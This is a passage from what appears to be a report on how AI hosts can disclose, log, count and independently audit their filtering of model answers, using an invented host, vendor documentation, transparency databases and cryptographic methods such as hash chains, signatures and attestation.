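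Anthropic gives the most detail, with five named categories for blocks: cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. The category can be empty, and Anthropic tells developers to treat that as a normal result. Most blocks come with a readable explanation, but its wording may change, so software should display it and base decisions on the status.

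The stated reason can still be incomplete. Anthropic's developer guide describes the frontier category as help with competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. In the system card, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up AI development by companies without adequate safeguards. Both reasons may be true, but a developer who reads only the guide would take the category for an ordinary commercial restriction.

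OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error can have different causes. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, it may appear because OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access to a model after suspicious activity. For organisations whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, a single suspicious-looking request can also trigger it, and the error can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. Developers therefore can't always tell from the error code whether their app should ask the user to rephrase the question.

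Microsoft reports separate results for its content categories and for protected material. Google's codes include one for sensitive personal information. Amazon's standard response leaves out the model's name because the app normally chooses the model. If Amazon's router chooses instead, the trace identifies the model.

For legal blocks, these systems have no standard value to identify a court order or government demand, or the territory where a restriction applies. A status that describes how generation ended is also unsuitable for reporting a deletion in the middle. In the Lyon example, the model finished its ten sentences normally and the filter then removed two, so the status could truthfully be "completed". The host needs a separate list of interventions.

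### HTTP 451 as a precedent

Websites already have a standard code for content blocked for legal reasons. Web servers begin each response with a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a page they can't find. In February 2016 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, defined status code 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", in RFC 7725.

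Before HTTP status code 451 was introduced, a site that removed a page under a court order might return 404, as if the page didn't exist, or 403, meaning the server refuses access. Code 451 identifies blocks made for legal reasons, so software can count them across many sites. The standard also recommends explaining who demanded the block, which law applies, and which people and pages it covers.

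A server that blocks a page can add a link identifying who carried out the block, who may not be the party that demanded it. For instance, an internet provider might block a page because of a court order against someone else. AI hosts need to make the same distinction. A cloud host may delete a sentence from an answer because of a demand addressed to the app maker, and a user who wants to appeal needs to know which company to contact.

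An AI host could return HTTP status code 451 (Unavailable For Legal Reasons) when a legal rule stops a prompt before generation. The code works less well when a filter blocks output. A server sends its status before the text, so a streamed answer has already started with 200 by the time a filter stops it. And if the host delivers eight sentences out of ten, most of the answer is still available. Hosts could instead include the information that the 451 standard recommends in the response itself, where it can arrive at any point.

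RFC 7725 has the same limit as any voluntary code. It acknowledges that some authorities may forbid a server to reveal that it has blocked content, so the absence of a 451 response doesn't mean that no legal demand exists.

### What users lose when a reseller drops the fields

The host's status fields reach the reseller or app maker first. Many routers convert responses from different hosts into one common format, which may lack fields for some of the details.

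| Information dropped | Result for the app or its user |
|---|---|
| Status | A block with no text looks like an empty but successful answer |
| Category | The user can't tell a copyright block from a safety block |
| Model that answered | The customer credits or blames the wrong model |
| Point where a fallback took over | One answer appears to come from a single model |
| Request number | The host's support staff can't easily find the event |

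The first of these errors is easy to make with Anthropic's API, which returns a classifier block as a successful response with HTTP status 200. Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates won't detect these blocks. If a reseller also removes the "refusal" status, the block will look like a normal successful response in the app maker's records.

Dropping the fallback marker can also break the next turn of the conversation, which gives resellers a practical reason to keep it. When an app sends back reasoning from both models, Anthropic uses the marker's position to check that reasoning and rejects the request if the marker is missing.

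A user of a reseller's app may also be unable to appeal. OpenAI asks people who report repeated mistaken blocks to supply the exact message, the model, the time and the request number, if available. A user who saw only "Something went wrong" can supply little of this beyond the time.

Hosts also need information from app makers. OpenAI lets app makers attach a separate identifier to each user. Without it, OpenAI can cut off the whole organisation's access to a model because of one person's suspicious activity. The app's other users would then get errors because of someone else's requests, and a notice that their prompts were unsafe would be false.

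A contract between a host and a reseller can cover most of this in one clause that requires the reseller to pass on intervention fields unchanged and add a new entry for any change it makes itself. The reseller may translate the notice or fit it to the app's design, but shouldn't present a blocked answer as a network error.

### A notice and record for one legal block

Suppose a French court orders the invented host to stop repeating a false statement about Paul Girard. The host applies the order in France, and its filter deletes two of the ten sentences in the subscriber's answer. The app could display this below the remaining eight:

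> Our filter removed two sentences from this answer after the model wrote it. A legal restriction applies to this information in France. We sometimes remove information about people for legal reasons, and a removal does not mean that the person asked for it. You can appeal using the form below, quoting reference K7-4193.

The API response would carry the matching record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
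| Acted by | Host |
| Stage | Output, after generation |
| Action | Passage deleted |
| Text removed | Yes, two sentences |
| Reason category | Legal |
| Territory | France |
| Model requested | Model A |
| Model that answered | Model A |
| Reference | K7-4193 |
| Appeal | Web form, open for six months |

The app can build the notice from these values in any language. "Acted by" needs to name the company as well as its role if several companies handle the answer. Both model fields are filled in even though they match, because an empty field could mean either that there was no switch or that nobody recorded one. The six-month period is borrowed from the DSA's complaints rule.

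The notice goes at the end because a marker where the text was deleted could identify Girard. If the sentence before the gap introduces the firm's former director, most readers will guess whom the missing words described. When the deleted text is a song lyric or a dangerous instruction, a marker at the gap is more useful and less risky.

The reference should be random and different for each answer. If the host used the rule's number instead, people could compare notices from many prompts and work out which names the host had restricted. The host can still link each reference to its rule internally.

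The notice and the API record leave out Girard's name, the court and the disputed statement. App makers will see the record and may show it to anyone, so the host should treat it as public.

### Three levels of detail

The right amount of detail depends mostly on whom it could harm.

| Level | What the user learns | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | That the host changed or withheld text, and how to appeal | A secrecy order forbids more, or the category itself would expose someone |
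| Standard | Also the stage, category, territory and type of change | Most safety, copyright and name blocks |
| Full | Also the rule or order, who requested it and, where lawful, what it covers | Public government orders, published company policies and requesters who agree to be named |

The standard level should be the default. Users learn from it whether rephrasing might help, whether the answer might differ in another country, and where to complain. OpenAI came fairly close to this with a notice for GPT-5.5. OpenAI told the user that the chat had been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, suggested rephrasing if this seemed wrong, and explained how to apply for authorised access, but didn't say whether a filter had stopped the request or the answer.

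Full detail is usually better in notices about government restrictions, such as the earlier example citing Thai law, because a government has no privacy interest like Girard's. Copyright notices call for a level of detail in between, since naming a music publisher does little harm but quoting the matched lyrics would reveal the text the filter was meant to block.

The minimal level of notice is easy to abuse because it saves the host work and embarrassment. The notice must still be true, and the host should have to record why it withheld the category and set a date to reconsider.

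A business customer may need more detail than the person using its app. A hospital testing a medical assistant, for example, could receive exact filter categories and scores under a confidentiality agreement. Its patients would still need a plain notice that an answer was changed, since they might act on an incomplete answer.

Users could start to ignore notices that appear often, but the invented host alters only three answers in a thousand. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would see a notice about once every 17 days on average. People who work on sensitive subjects would see notices far more often, and they have the most reason to want them.

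### Evidence on how people understand notices

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people understand notices that a host has removed text from an AI answer. Research on refusals and on social media covers related questions.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge ways a model might respond to a request it wouldn't fully satisfy. Giving general information without the actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The study measured how people felt about a response, not whether they knew what it left out. The result also suggests why a host might be tempted to weaken answers without telling users, who may prefer a partial answer to an open refusal. A partial answer with a notice could keep much of that benefit, though the study didn't test this.

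Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation when moderators removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people, which suggests that automatic notices could be useful. But moderators chose when to explain, so other differences between the cases may account for some of the effect. Reddit users also knew what the moderators had removed, whereas someone who receives an altered AI answer may not have seen the original.

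A host could test its own notices fairly cheaply by showing people the same shortened answer with one of several notices, or none. It would then ask them who removed the text, whether the model had refused, and whether the person mentioned had requested the removal. Each version would need about 360 people to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 60 to 70 percent. The question about who requested the removal matters most for name blocks, because a notice that leads readers to blame the wrong person can do harm even if every word is accurate.

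## Keeping logs and publishing counts from them

The reference number in the Lyon notice, K7-4193, is useful only if the host can use it to find the answer in its event log. Staff also need the log to decide appeals, and the host needs it to publish counts that others can check.

### What each entry contains

Here is an invented entry for the answer that lost two sentences about Paul Girard:

| Field | Value | Why the host needs it |
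|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 December 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | To match the entry to a complaint |
| Model and version | Model A, version 3 | A new version may trigger a filter more often |
| Filter and version | Name filter, version 12 | A new filter can change the counts overnight |
| Rule triggered | Rule 88 | Leads to the record for that block |
| Stage | Output, after generation | Separates this from an input block |
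| Action | Passage deleted, two sentences | Separates this from a full block |
| Reason category | Legal | Supplies the public count |
| Territory | France, estimated from IP address | Shows where the host applied the rule, and how it located the user |
| Legal demand | Order 31, in a restricted file | Lets an authorised reviewer read the order |
| Notice sent | Yes, with reference K7-4193 | Shows whether the user could have known |
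| Appeal result | None yet | Shows whether the host reversed the decision |

Each log entry should include the filter version, because a change in the filter can look like a change in what people ask. For example, lowering a classifier's threshold increases the number of blocks even if the answers stay the same, so the entry for a classifier block should also include the score and the threshold.

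Some answers trigger two rules. The log entry can list both but should mark one as the main reason, or the category counts will add up to more than the actual total of 6,000 a day. Repeated attempts also raise the count, so each entry should include a random code for the conversation. The host can then count conversations as well as answers without putting account names in the log.

The "notice sent" field needs separate values for whether the host sent the notice to an app and whether the app confirmed displaying it. The host often won't know whether the app displayed the notice, and it should then leave the second value blank instead of assuming the user saw the message.

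### Keeping the raw output, a hash or nothing

Storage cost is a poor reason to discard text. At 2 KB each, 6,000 log entries a day take up 12 MB, or about 4.4 GB a year. Keeping the raw output of every altered answer, at 3 KB each, would add at most 6.6 GB a year. Keeping all 2,000,000 raw outputs would take 6 GB a day, or about 2.2 TB a year, which still fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Privacy is a reason to log only the alterations and not every answer. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. The invented host delivers 99.7 percent of its answers unaltered, and an event log doesn't need to include them.

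Hosts face a harder choice about keeping the original text of altered answers. Without it, a reviewer can't tell whether a block on one person's name caught someone else with the same name, and has no record against which to check an appeal. But a log of original answers also contains the material that somebody wanted suppressed, such as false accusations, and some of it may be illegal to keep. For instance, a log of ChatGPT's blocked answers could contain lyrics that the Munich injunction forbids OpenAI to store in Germany.

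One compromise is to keep a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a different code, and nobody can recover the text from the code. If someone later produces what they say is the raw output, the host can hash it and compare the codes. A hash alone is of little use to someone reviewing an appeal, because they can't read the output from it.

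A plain hash also protects names badly, because an attacker can hash every likely name and look for a match. 5,000 first names and 100,000 surnames make 500 million combinations, which a computer testing 10 million a second can try in 50 seconds. Hashing the whole answer doesn't always help. If a filter replaced only a name, anyone with the delivered output can substitute candidate names at that point and hash each version.

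The host can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it. The attacker would then have to guess the number as well, which is infeasible if the host keeps it secret. If the number were stored beside the hash, an attacker who obtained both would only have to guess the text.

A host could reasonably put the hash in the event log and keep the text and its random number in a separate encrypted file that only reviewers can open. Keeping them for six months would match the appeal period in the Lyon notice. The host would then delete the text and the number, unless an appeal is pending. The hash would stay in the log, but without the number nobody could test guesses against it.

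### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A court can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order included temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. OpenAI called the order an "overreach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein told the company to keep preserving the logs, Law360 reported.

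The general duty ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers identified.

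On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused to reconsider in December, finding that OpenAI hadn't shown how users' privacy was at risk when the company had removed identifying details and a protective order restricted the use of the data. Stein upheld her rulings. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang had also rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations involving the publishers and produce only those.

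Twenty million answers is ten days of the hypothetical host's traffic, and most of the logs OpenAI had to produce presumably had nothing to do with newspapers. Removing names doesn't fully protect users, because someone who describes a rare illness and a small employer may still be recognisable. But the publishers needed the text, because a log containing only categories and times couldn't have shown whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

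A host can't promise users that it will always delete on schedule, but it can prepare for an order like this one. If it stores text separately from event entries and can pause deletion for one filter, country or group of accounts, it can offer a court something narrower than preserving everything. The September agreement covered a narrow group of that kind, after more than four months of blanket preservation.

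### Making changes to the log visible

The people who run the log may have reasons to alter it, for example after a journalist asks about a block. A *hash chain* makes later changes visible:

1. The host hashes the first entry of the day.
2. It attaches that hash to the second entry and hashes the two together.
3. It does the same for every new entry, so the last hash of the day depends on all the entries before it.
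4. At midnight it sends the last hash to people outside the company, such as a regulator and several large customers.

If someone later changes the reason in entry 2,000 from "legal" to "safety", the hash of that entry changes, and so do the hashes of the 4,000 entries after it. The last hash then no longer matches the copy kept outside the company. Without that copy, the host could recompute the whole chain in less than a second and nobody would notice.

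Checking one entry in a hash chain means going through all the later ones. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, A, B, C and D, the host hashes each one. It then hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results into a single *root*, which it publishes. To show that C is in the log, the host supplies entry C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The person checking can rebuild the root from these and compare it with the published one.

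Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so checking one of a day's 6,000 entries takes at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. The subscriber in Lyon could confirm that entry K7-4193 is in the log without seeing anyone else's entry. Each entry needs its own secret random number, or the subscriber could use a neighbouring entry's hash to guess its contents. Browsers already rely on public logs built this way, called Certificate Transparency, to help detect fraudulent website certificates.

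Nobody may edit the log, so when the host reverses a decision on appeal or corrects an error, it adds a new entry that refers to the old one. An entry added three weeks late falls under a later day's root, so the delay is also visible.

Matching hashes do not show that the host logged every event. If a filter deletes a sentence and writes nothing to the log, every hash will still match. The hashes will also match if an entry was false when it was written. The host could also give one root to the regulator and another to its customers, who would discover this only by comparing the roots they received.

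The host can reduce accidental gaps in the log by designing the filter so that it can't release an altered answer until the log has accepted an entry. Users can check that the entry exists if they received a notice, but not if text was removed silently. The host could also log hashes of the raw and delivered output for all 2,000,000 answers, which would take 128 MB a day. A dishonest host could still hash the altered text in place of the raw output, and the two hashes would match.

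### Choosing the denominator

The host can count its interventions from this log, but the same count can look trivial or total depending on which total the host divides it by. In the earlier example, one order accounts for all 60 daily regional blocks. Those blocks are 0.15% of the 40,000 answers that people in the country concerned receive each day, but 100% of the answers on the banned subject, because the location filter catches every one.

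| The 60 regional blocks as a share of | Number of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All answers worldwide | 2,000,000 | 0.003% |
| All interventions | 6,000 | 1% |
| All answers in that country | 40,000 | 0.15% |
| Answers in that country on the banned subject | 60 | 100% |

All four percentages are correct. If a report gave only the worldwide share, people in that country wouldn't learn from it that they can't get any answer on the subject. The host should print the raw count, the worldwide share and the share within the country, and describe the subject in words where the law permits. The log alone can't supply the last row because it has no entries for answers the filter missed. Staff would have to estimate the number of those from a sample.

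The denominator of a published rate can also be wrong. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even when they added every business and the average number of foreign tourists to the population, YouTube's figure was 1.65 times the possible maximum. Any rate per Dutch user based on that figure would be at least 39 percent too low.

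Figures in the same report may also cover different places. Mozilla's *2025 Transparency Reports* (2026) explains that its EU report limits law enforcement requests to the EU but gives worldwide figures for copyright notices, because Mozilla doesn't track those by country. A reader who missed that explanation and divided one figure by the other would get a meaningless ratio.

### How merged categories hide legal orders

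Suppose the invented host reports safety and regional blocks together as "safety and compliance", with a daily count of 4,860. If governments then double regional blocks from 60 to 120, the count rises by about 1 percent, to 4,920. Nobody could see the change, because a count of that size would vary by about 70 through chance alone.

The same thing happens in real data on a much larger scale. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a site that summarises the European database of moderation decisions, warns that a few marketplaces dominate the totals. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, so the overall trend mostly reflects shopping.

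Demands and actions also need separate columns. Google Search processed more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, but many concerned pages Google had never indexed. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for websites, separates the two in its report on the content it hosts. In the second half of 2025, it received 121,681 copyright reports and acted on 67,941. It also received 176 reports of threats and acted on 7, which a combined total would hide.

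A quarterly report from the invented host might look like this, with made-up figures for the safety and copyright rules and for appeals:

| Who asked for the change | Rules in force | Answers altered | Appeals | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the host's own safety policy) | 14 | 436,800 | 1,310 | 393 |
| Copyright owners | 25 | 81,900 | 164 | 41 |
| People named in answers | 10 | 21,840 | 96 | 58 |
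| Governments and courts | 1 | 5,460 | 12 | 0 |

The host reversed 60 percent of the name blocks that people appealed, but the error rate for all name blocks may differ, because namesakes have more reason to appeal than people who were asking about the complainant. To estimate that rate, the host needs the random sample of blocks described earlier. The zero in the last row doesn't show that those appeals were weak, since a host usually can't reverse a court's order however good the appeal is.

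The first row should carry a note on any blocks whose rule record lists an official's request under "prompted by".

### Rules for small counts

Small counts can identify people. Suppose twelve people asked the host for name blocks in one quarter: six in France, five in Germany and one in Australia. If the news has reported that an Australian mayor complained about the host's chatbot, readers can use the "1" beside Australia to confirm what the host did about the complaint.

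Statistical offices commonly hide counts below a threshold such as five. Hiding the Australian number isn't enough here, because a reader can subtract eleven from the total of twelve. The host could instead combine Australia and Germany into "other countries: 6". A workable set of rules would be:

- For requests by private people, print counts from one to four as "1–4", and print zero as zero.
- Check whether totals, other tables or earlier reports would reveal a hidden number by subtraction. If so, combine countries or categories.
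- Print the exact number of government orders, even if it is one, unless the law forbids it.
- Publish counts of altered answers by quarter, since a single block in a small country on a particular day could expose the user who asked.

The rule for governments is stricter because agencies have no privacy to protect. If a secrecy order forces the host to publish a range, the host should cite the order as the reason in its report.

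### Lumen and the quality of published demands

Counts show how many demands a host received, but readers need to see the demands to judge them. Lumen, which began in 2002 as a project at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, publishes copies of takedown demands that companies choose to share. By mid-2025 it held about 43 million notices covering almost 10 billion web addresses, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen*. An example notice in Lumen's *Researchers* includes the dates, sender, recipient, jurisdiction and action taken.

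Lumen doesn't authenticate the notices, and its *About Us* page warns that a notice's presence in the database doesn't mean the recipient acted on it. The best-known study of the notices' quality, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017), used a random sample from more than 108 million requests to remove pages from Google Search. About 28.4 percent of the sampled requests raised clear questions about their validity, and 4.2 percent targeted pages that didn't contain the work in question, according to Search Engine Land's *Columbia University researchers claim 28% of Google’s URL takedown requests are invalid*. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that news reports applied the result to all takedown requests, when the study covered only those in Lumen, which mostly went to Google.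 The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that requests elsewhere are valid.

Some demands are fraudulent. The law professor Eugene Volokh used Lumen to investigate forged court orders, according to Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices*. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a more recent example, a false copyright claim that briefly suppressed an article about a search-marketing firm. If an AI host published the demands it received, outsiders could catch forgeries that its own lawyers had missed.

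That benefit depends on detail, which is a problem for name blocks. Lumen argues that copyright notices are meaningless for research without the complainant's name and the address of the material. For defamation, Google withholds the sender's name and removes it from any web address that contains it. An AI host would have to withhold even more, because the blocking rule is the name itself. It could publish the redacted demand and let vetted researchers read the rest. Lumen similarly lets the public open one full notice a day per email address and lets researchers apply for more. Someone then has to decide who counts as a researcher, and Hacking But Legal's *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations* criticises how Lumen uses that power.

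The greater weakness is that sharing is voluntary. Of the 25 organisations that Lumen lists as past or present contributors, 15 have stopped or paused, including X, Reddit and YouTube. X stopped in April 2023 to review its data-sharing policies. Researchers can't tell from the database whether X has received fewer demands since then.

Two of Lumen's practices would suit AI hosts. When Google can't share a demand, it can refer to a placeholder, so readers know something is missing. Meta commits to publishing a summary of what it did in response to each order it shares. For an AI host, that summary could be the rule's number and the count of answers it altered.

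### The DSA Transparency Database

Unlike Lumen, which collects demands, the European Commission's DSA Transparency Database collects platforms' moderation decisions. Article 24(5) of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to submit a statement of reasons for each decision "without undue delay" and without personal data. A private chat service has no such duty, but the database is the largest existing test of what an AI host's public event log might look like. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early study, calls the database revolutionary compared with ordinary transparency reports because it is live and close to raw data.

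The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires platforms to enter, for each statement, the territory, the legal or contractual ground, the category, the facts, and whether software found the content or made the decision. Each statement also needs a unique number, and the system rejects duplicates. An AI host could adopt most of this schema, but it would need to add values for a rewritten passage or a switch to another model, and to allow countries outside Europe in the territory field.

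The field for the source of a decision has four values: a notice of illegal content, a notice from an approved "trusted flagger", other notification, and the platform's own initiative. None covers a court or government order, presumably because Article 17 exempts official orders from statements of reasons. If the invented host copied this list unchanged, it would have to record its 60 regional blocks under "other notification" or leave them out of the log.

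Published data can also omit the territory where a restriction applies. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) used 439 million statements to study, among other things, where in Europe platforms applied their restrictions. But the European Commission leaves territory out of the smaller "light" files it offers for download, so anyone who needs it has to use the full files.

Researchers have found serious problems with the entries themselves. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days and found widespread inconsistencies, most of all at X. Trujillo and colleagues repeated the exercise with 630 million statements from the second half of 2025, after the Commission had standardised the platforms' own reports. They compared the two sources for actions that platforms took on their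 own initiative under their terms, where the numbers should match:

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

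Snapchat's figures for notices of illegal content differed in the opposite direction, with 1,755,538 actions in the database and 2,961 in its report. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms run the two kinds of reporting through partly separate processes. X is the clearest example, since its report was among the best of the eight but its database entries were the worst. Half of X's statements arrived more than a month after the decision.

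Automatic checks don't solve this. The database rejects "maybe" in the field for automated decisions, but it accepted about 218,000 statements from X. In them, X classified nearly everything as synthetic media and said it had acted without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) attributes the problem to self-reporting, which lets companies choose what to disclose, and to forms that accept vague answers.

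An AI host can avoid the mismatch between sources by producing everything it reports from one event log. If its quarterly report lists 5,460 blocks under government orders, a search of the log for that category and those dates should return 5,460 entries. Trujillo and colleagues also recommend checking reports automatically before publication and hashing the files that companies submit. The host could publish the search it used for each number alongside the hash of the log, so that anyone with access to the entries can rerun it.

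## Auditing a host with access to its systems

A host's log can pass every hash check even when a filter deletes sentences without logging the deletions. To find such a filter, someone outside the company has to see the text before and after filtering. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check the safety and security claims of the most advanced developers. An audit of filtering could borrow much of this procedure, with the narrower main aim of checking whether the log accounts for every answer the host altered.

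### Fixing the claims and listing the filters

The auditor first turns the host's public statements into claims that a test could prove false. "We are open about moderation" is too vague to test. The invented host might claim that it altered 546,000 answers last quarter, that each has a log entry in the right category, and that every other answer matches its raw output. The auditor then writes down the tests and the pass marks before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend this so that no one can redefine success afterwards.

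Next, the host gives the auditor a list of everything in its deployment layer that can change an answer, including filters, thresholds, block lists, hidden instructions and routing rules. The auditor can check this list against the code running in production and invoices from outside filtering services.

The system under audit must also be the one that customers use. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a new routing rule or a relaxed threshold makes a finding out of date within days or weeks. The auditor can hash each filter's files at the start and recheck them on random dates.

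### Comparing raw and delivered output

Even the most basic of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues describe includes the ability to switch safety classifiers on and off. An auditor could run each prompt once with the classifiers on and once with them off, but the two answers may differ even if the classifiers change nothing, because models usually pick their words partly at random. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that rounding also causes differences, since a computer can get slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order. It proposes a repeatable mode that hosts would need only for tasks such as auditing.

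For output filters, the auditor can avoid this problem by generating each answer once and copying the text before and after filtering. Any difference between the two copies then comes from the host's filters. Input blocks and hidden instructions act before the model produces any output to copy, so the auditor needs runs with these controls on and off, either in a repeatable mode or with many repetitions.

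The auditor then looks up each answer in the event log. With 2,000 sensitive prompts, the results might look like this:

| Raw and delivered text | Log entry | Answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | None | 1,696 | No output intervention |
| Different | Correct | 288 | A properly logged intervention |
| Different | Missing | 9 | An undisclosed filter or a logging fault |
| Different | Wrong category | 3 | A false or careless reason |
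| Same | Present | 4 | A filter flagged the text but let it through |

The nine missing entries matter most. If they all came from one version of the app, the cause is probably a bug. If they all concern one company, the auditor should look for a rule that the inventory left out.

### How many "unaltered" answers to check

To estimate how often the host alters ordinary answers without logging it, the auditor draws a random sample of delivered answers that the host counts as unaltered. The auditor can't estimate this rate from sensitive prompts.

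If the host secretly altered a share *p* of its answers, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all unaltered is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered answer when *p* is 0.1 percent, the auditor needs 0.999 to the power *n* to be no more than 0.05, so it must check at least 2,995 answers. For small rates, dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same result, which here is about 3,000.

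| Undisclosed alterations | Per day at the invented host | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.012%, as common as all name blocks | 240 | 25,000 |
| 0.003%, as common as all regional blocks | 60 | 100,000 |
| 0.00075%, as common as blocks on one unusual name | 15 | 400,000 |

A sample of 3,000 answers can miss hidden blocks. The hypothetical host could hide all its name and regional blocks and still have about a 64 percent chance of passing. Auditors should also draw the answers from different conversations and from the whole quarter, since a filter may have run for only a week.

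Larger samples needn't add much work, because a program can compare 100,000 pairs of texts almost as easily as 3,000. Staff have to read only the pairs that differ, and some of those differences will be harmless, such as a changed line break. Collecting the pairs is harder, because a host normally has no reason to keep the raw output of unaltered answers, so the auditor needs a recorder between the model and the filters. The recorder can compare each raw output with the final answer in memory and save only the pairs that differ, which keeps most private conversations out of the audit.

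### Why name blocks need targeted prompts

An auditor who reviews every answer from a sampling period will still miss a blocked name if nobody asked about it. The auditor can instead send short texts containing names straight to the output filter, without running the model. A computer can test a million names this way. The names should include those of people who have complained publicly about chatbots, along with others drawn at random. Some filters act only when a second word such as "bribery" appears, so the auditor needs to test each name in several sentences.

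Once a targeted test has revealed a blocked name, the recorder can count how many answers the rule affects.

### Reviewing legal demands and reporting

The auditor traces rules back to the legal demands behind them and checks that each rule covers no more text, territory or time than the demand required. They also search the legal department's correspondence for demands and look for the rule or decision that followed each one, which can uncover an official's email that led to a "safety" rule.

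The invented host has only 36 rules that outsiders asked for, so the auditor can read them all. A larger host might receive thousands of demands a quarter. If it mishandled 5 percent of them, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one mistake.

Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and put its objections on record. They would also have each conclusion expire when its assumptions no longer hold. A conclusion might read: "We checked 100,000 answers delivered between July and September and found no unlogged alteration. This finding applies to name filter version 12."

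By one very uncertain estimate, a basic audit of one advanced AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level up would cost $1 million or more. An audit limited to filtering should cost less, but a small host might still struggle to pay for it.

### Signing the raw output at the model

Some technical methods could supply evidence with every answer, so users rely less on the host's word between audits. The simplest is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The server running the model signs a hash of the raw output, and the user's app hashes the text it receives. If the hashes differ, somebody has changed the text.

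*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) argues for signatures on a model's responses when a relay passes them to software that acts on them. Statistical tests of the text can miss tampering by the relay, because it can send an altered draft back to the model and have it rewrite the surrounding prose, which produces a genuine sample of the model's writing. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that can follow an answer through several companies and cover the changes each one makes.

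Signing takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. But *AEX* does not prove which weights produced an answer, whether hidden prompts influenced it or whether a recorded change was reasonable. A dishonest signer can also sign anything, including the cached or templated responses that *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lists among the threats. Signatures work best when the signer and the editor are different companies, such as a developer and a reseller, because a host that runs both the model and the filter could sign the text after filtering it.

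### Proving that a stated filter ran

*Attestation* is cryptographic evidence that a stated program ran on stated hardware. The program runs in a protected area of the processor that even the machine's owner can't read or change. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code. The hardware later signs a document containing that hash and a second hash of the user's input and the answer. Anyone with the source code can compute the expected hash and compare it with the signed one.

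In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to prove that an open-source filter had handled an AI agent's answer. They ran the filter and the agent in a protected area on Amazon's cloud and kept the agent's design private. They then tampered with the filter's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the checks caught every case.

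Filtering and generating answers took 25 to 38 percent longer than on an ordinary server. Producing each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much, mainly because the protected area needed more memory, but the increase was from one cent an hour to 19. The language model ran elsewhere, so these figures don't include the time or money needed to protect a large model.

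Jin and colleagues warn against treating the proof as evidence of safety. One of their filters caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and a developer can study an open-source filter to find ways around it. The proof is also incomplete as disclosure, because the agent is private and its owner could hide a second filter inside it without invalidating the attestation. The attestation could prove that nothing else changed the answer only if the attested program included everything between the model and the user.

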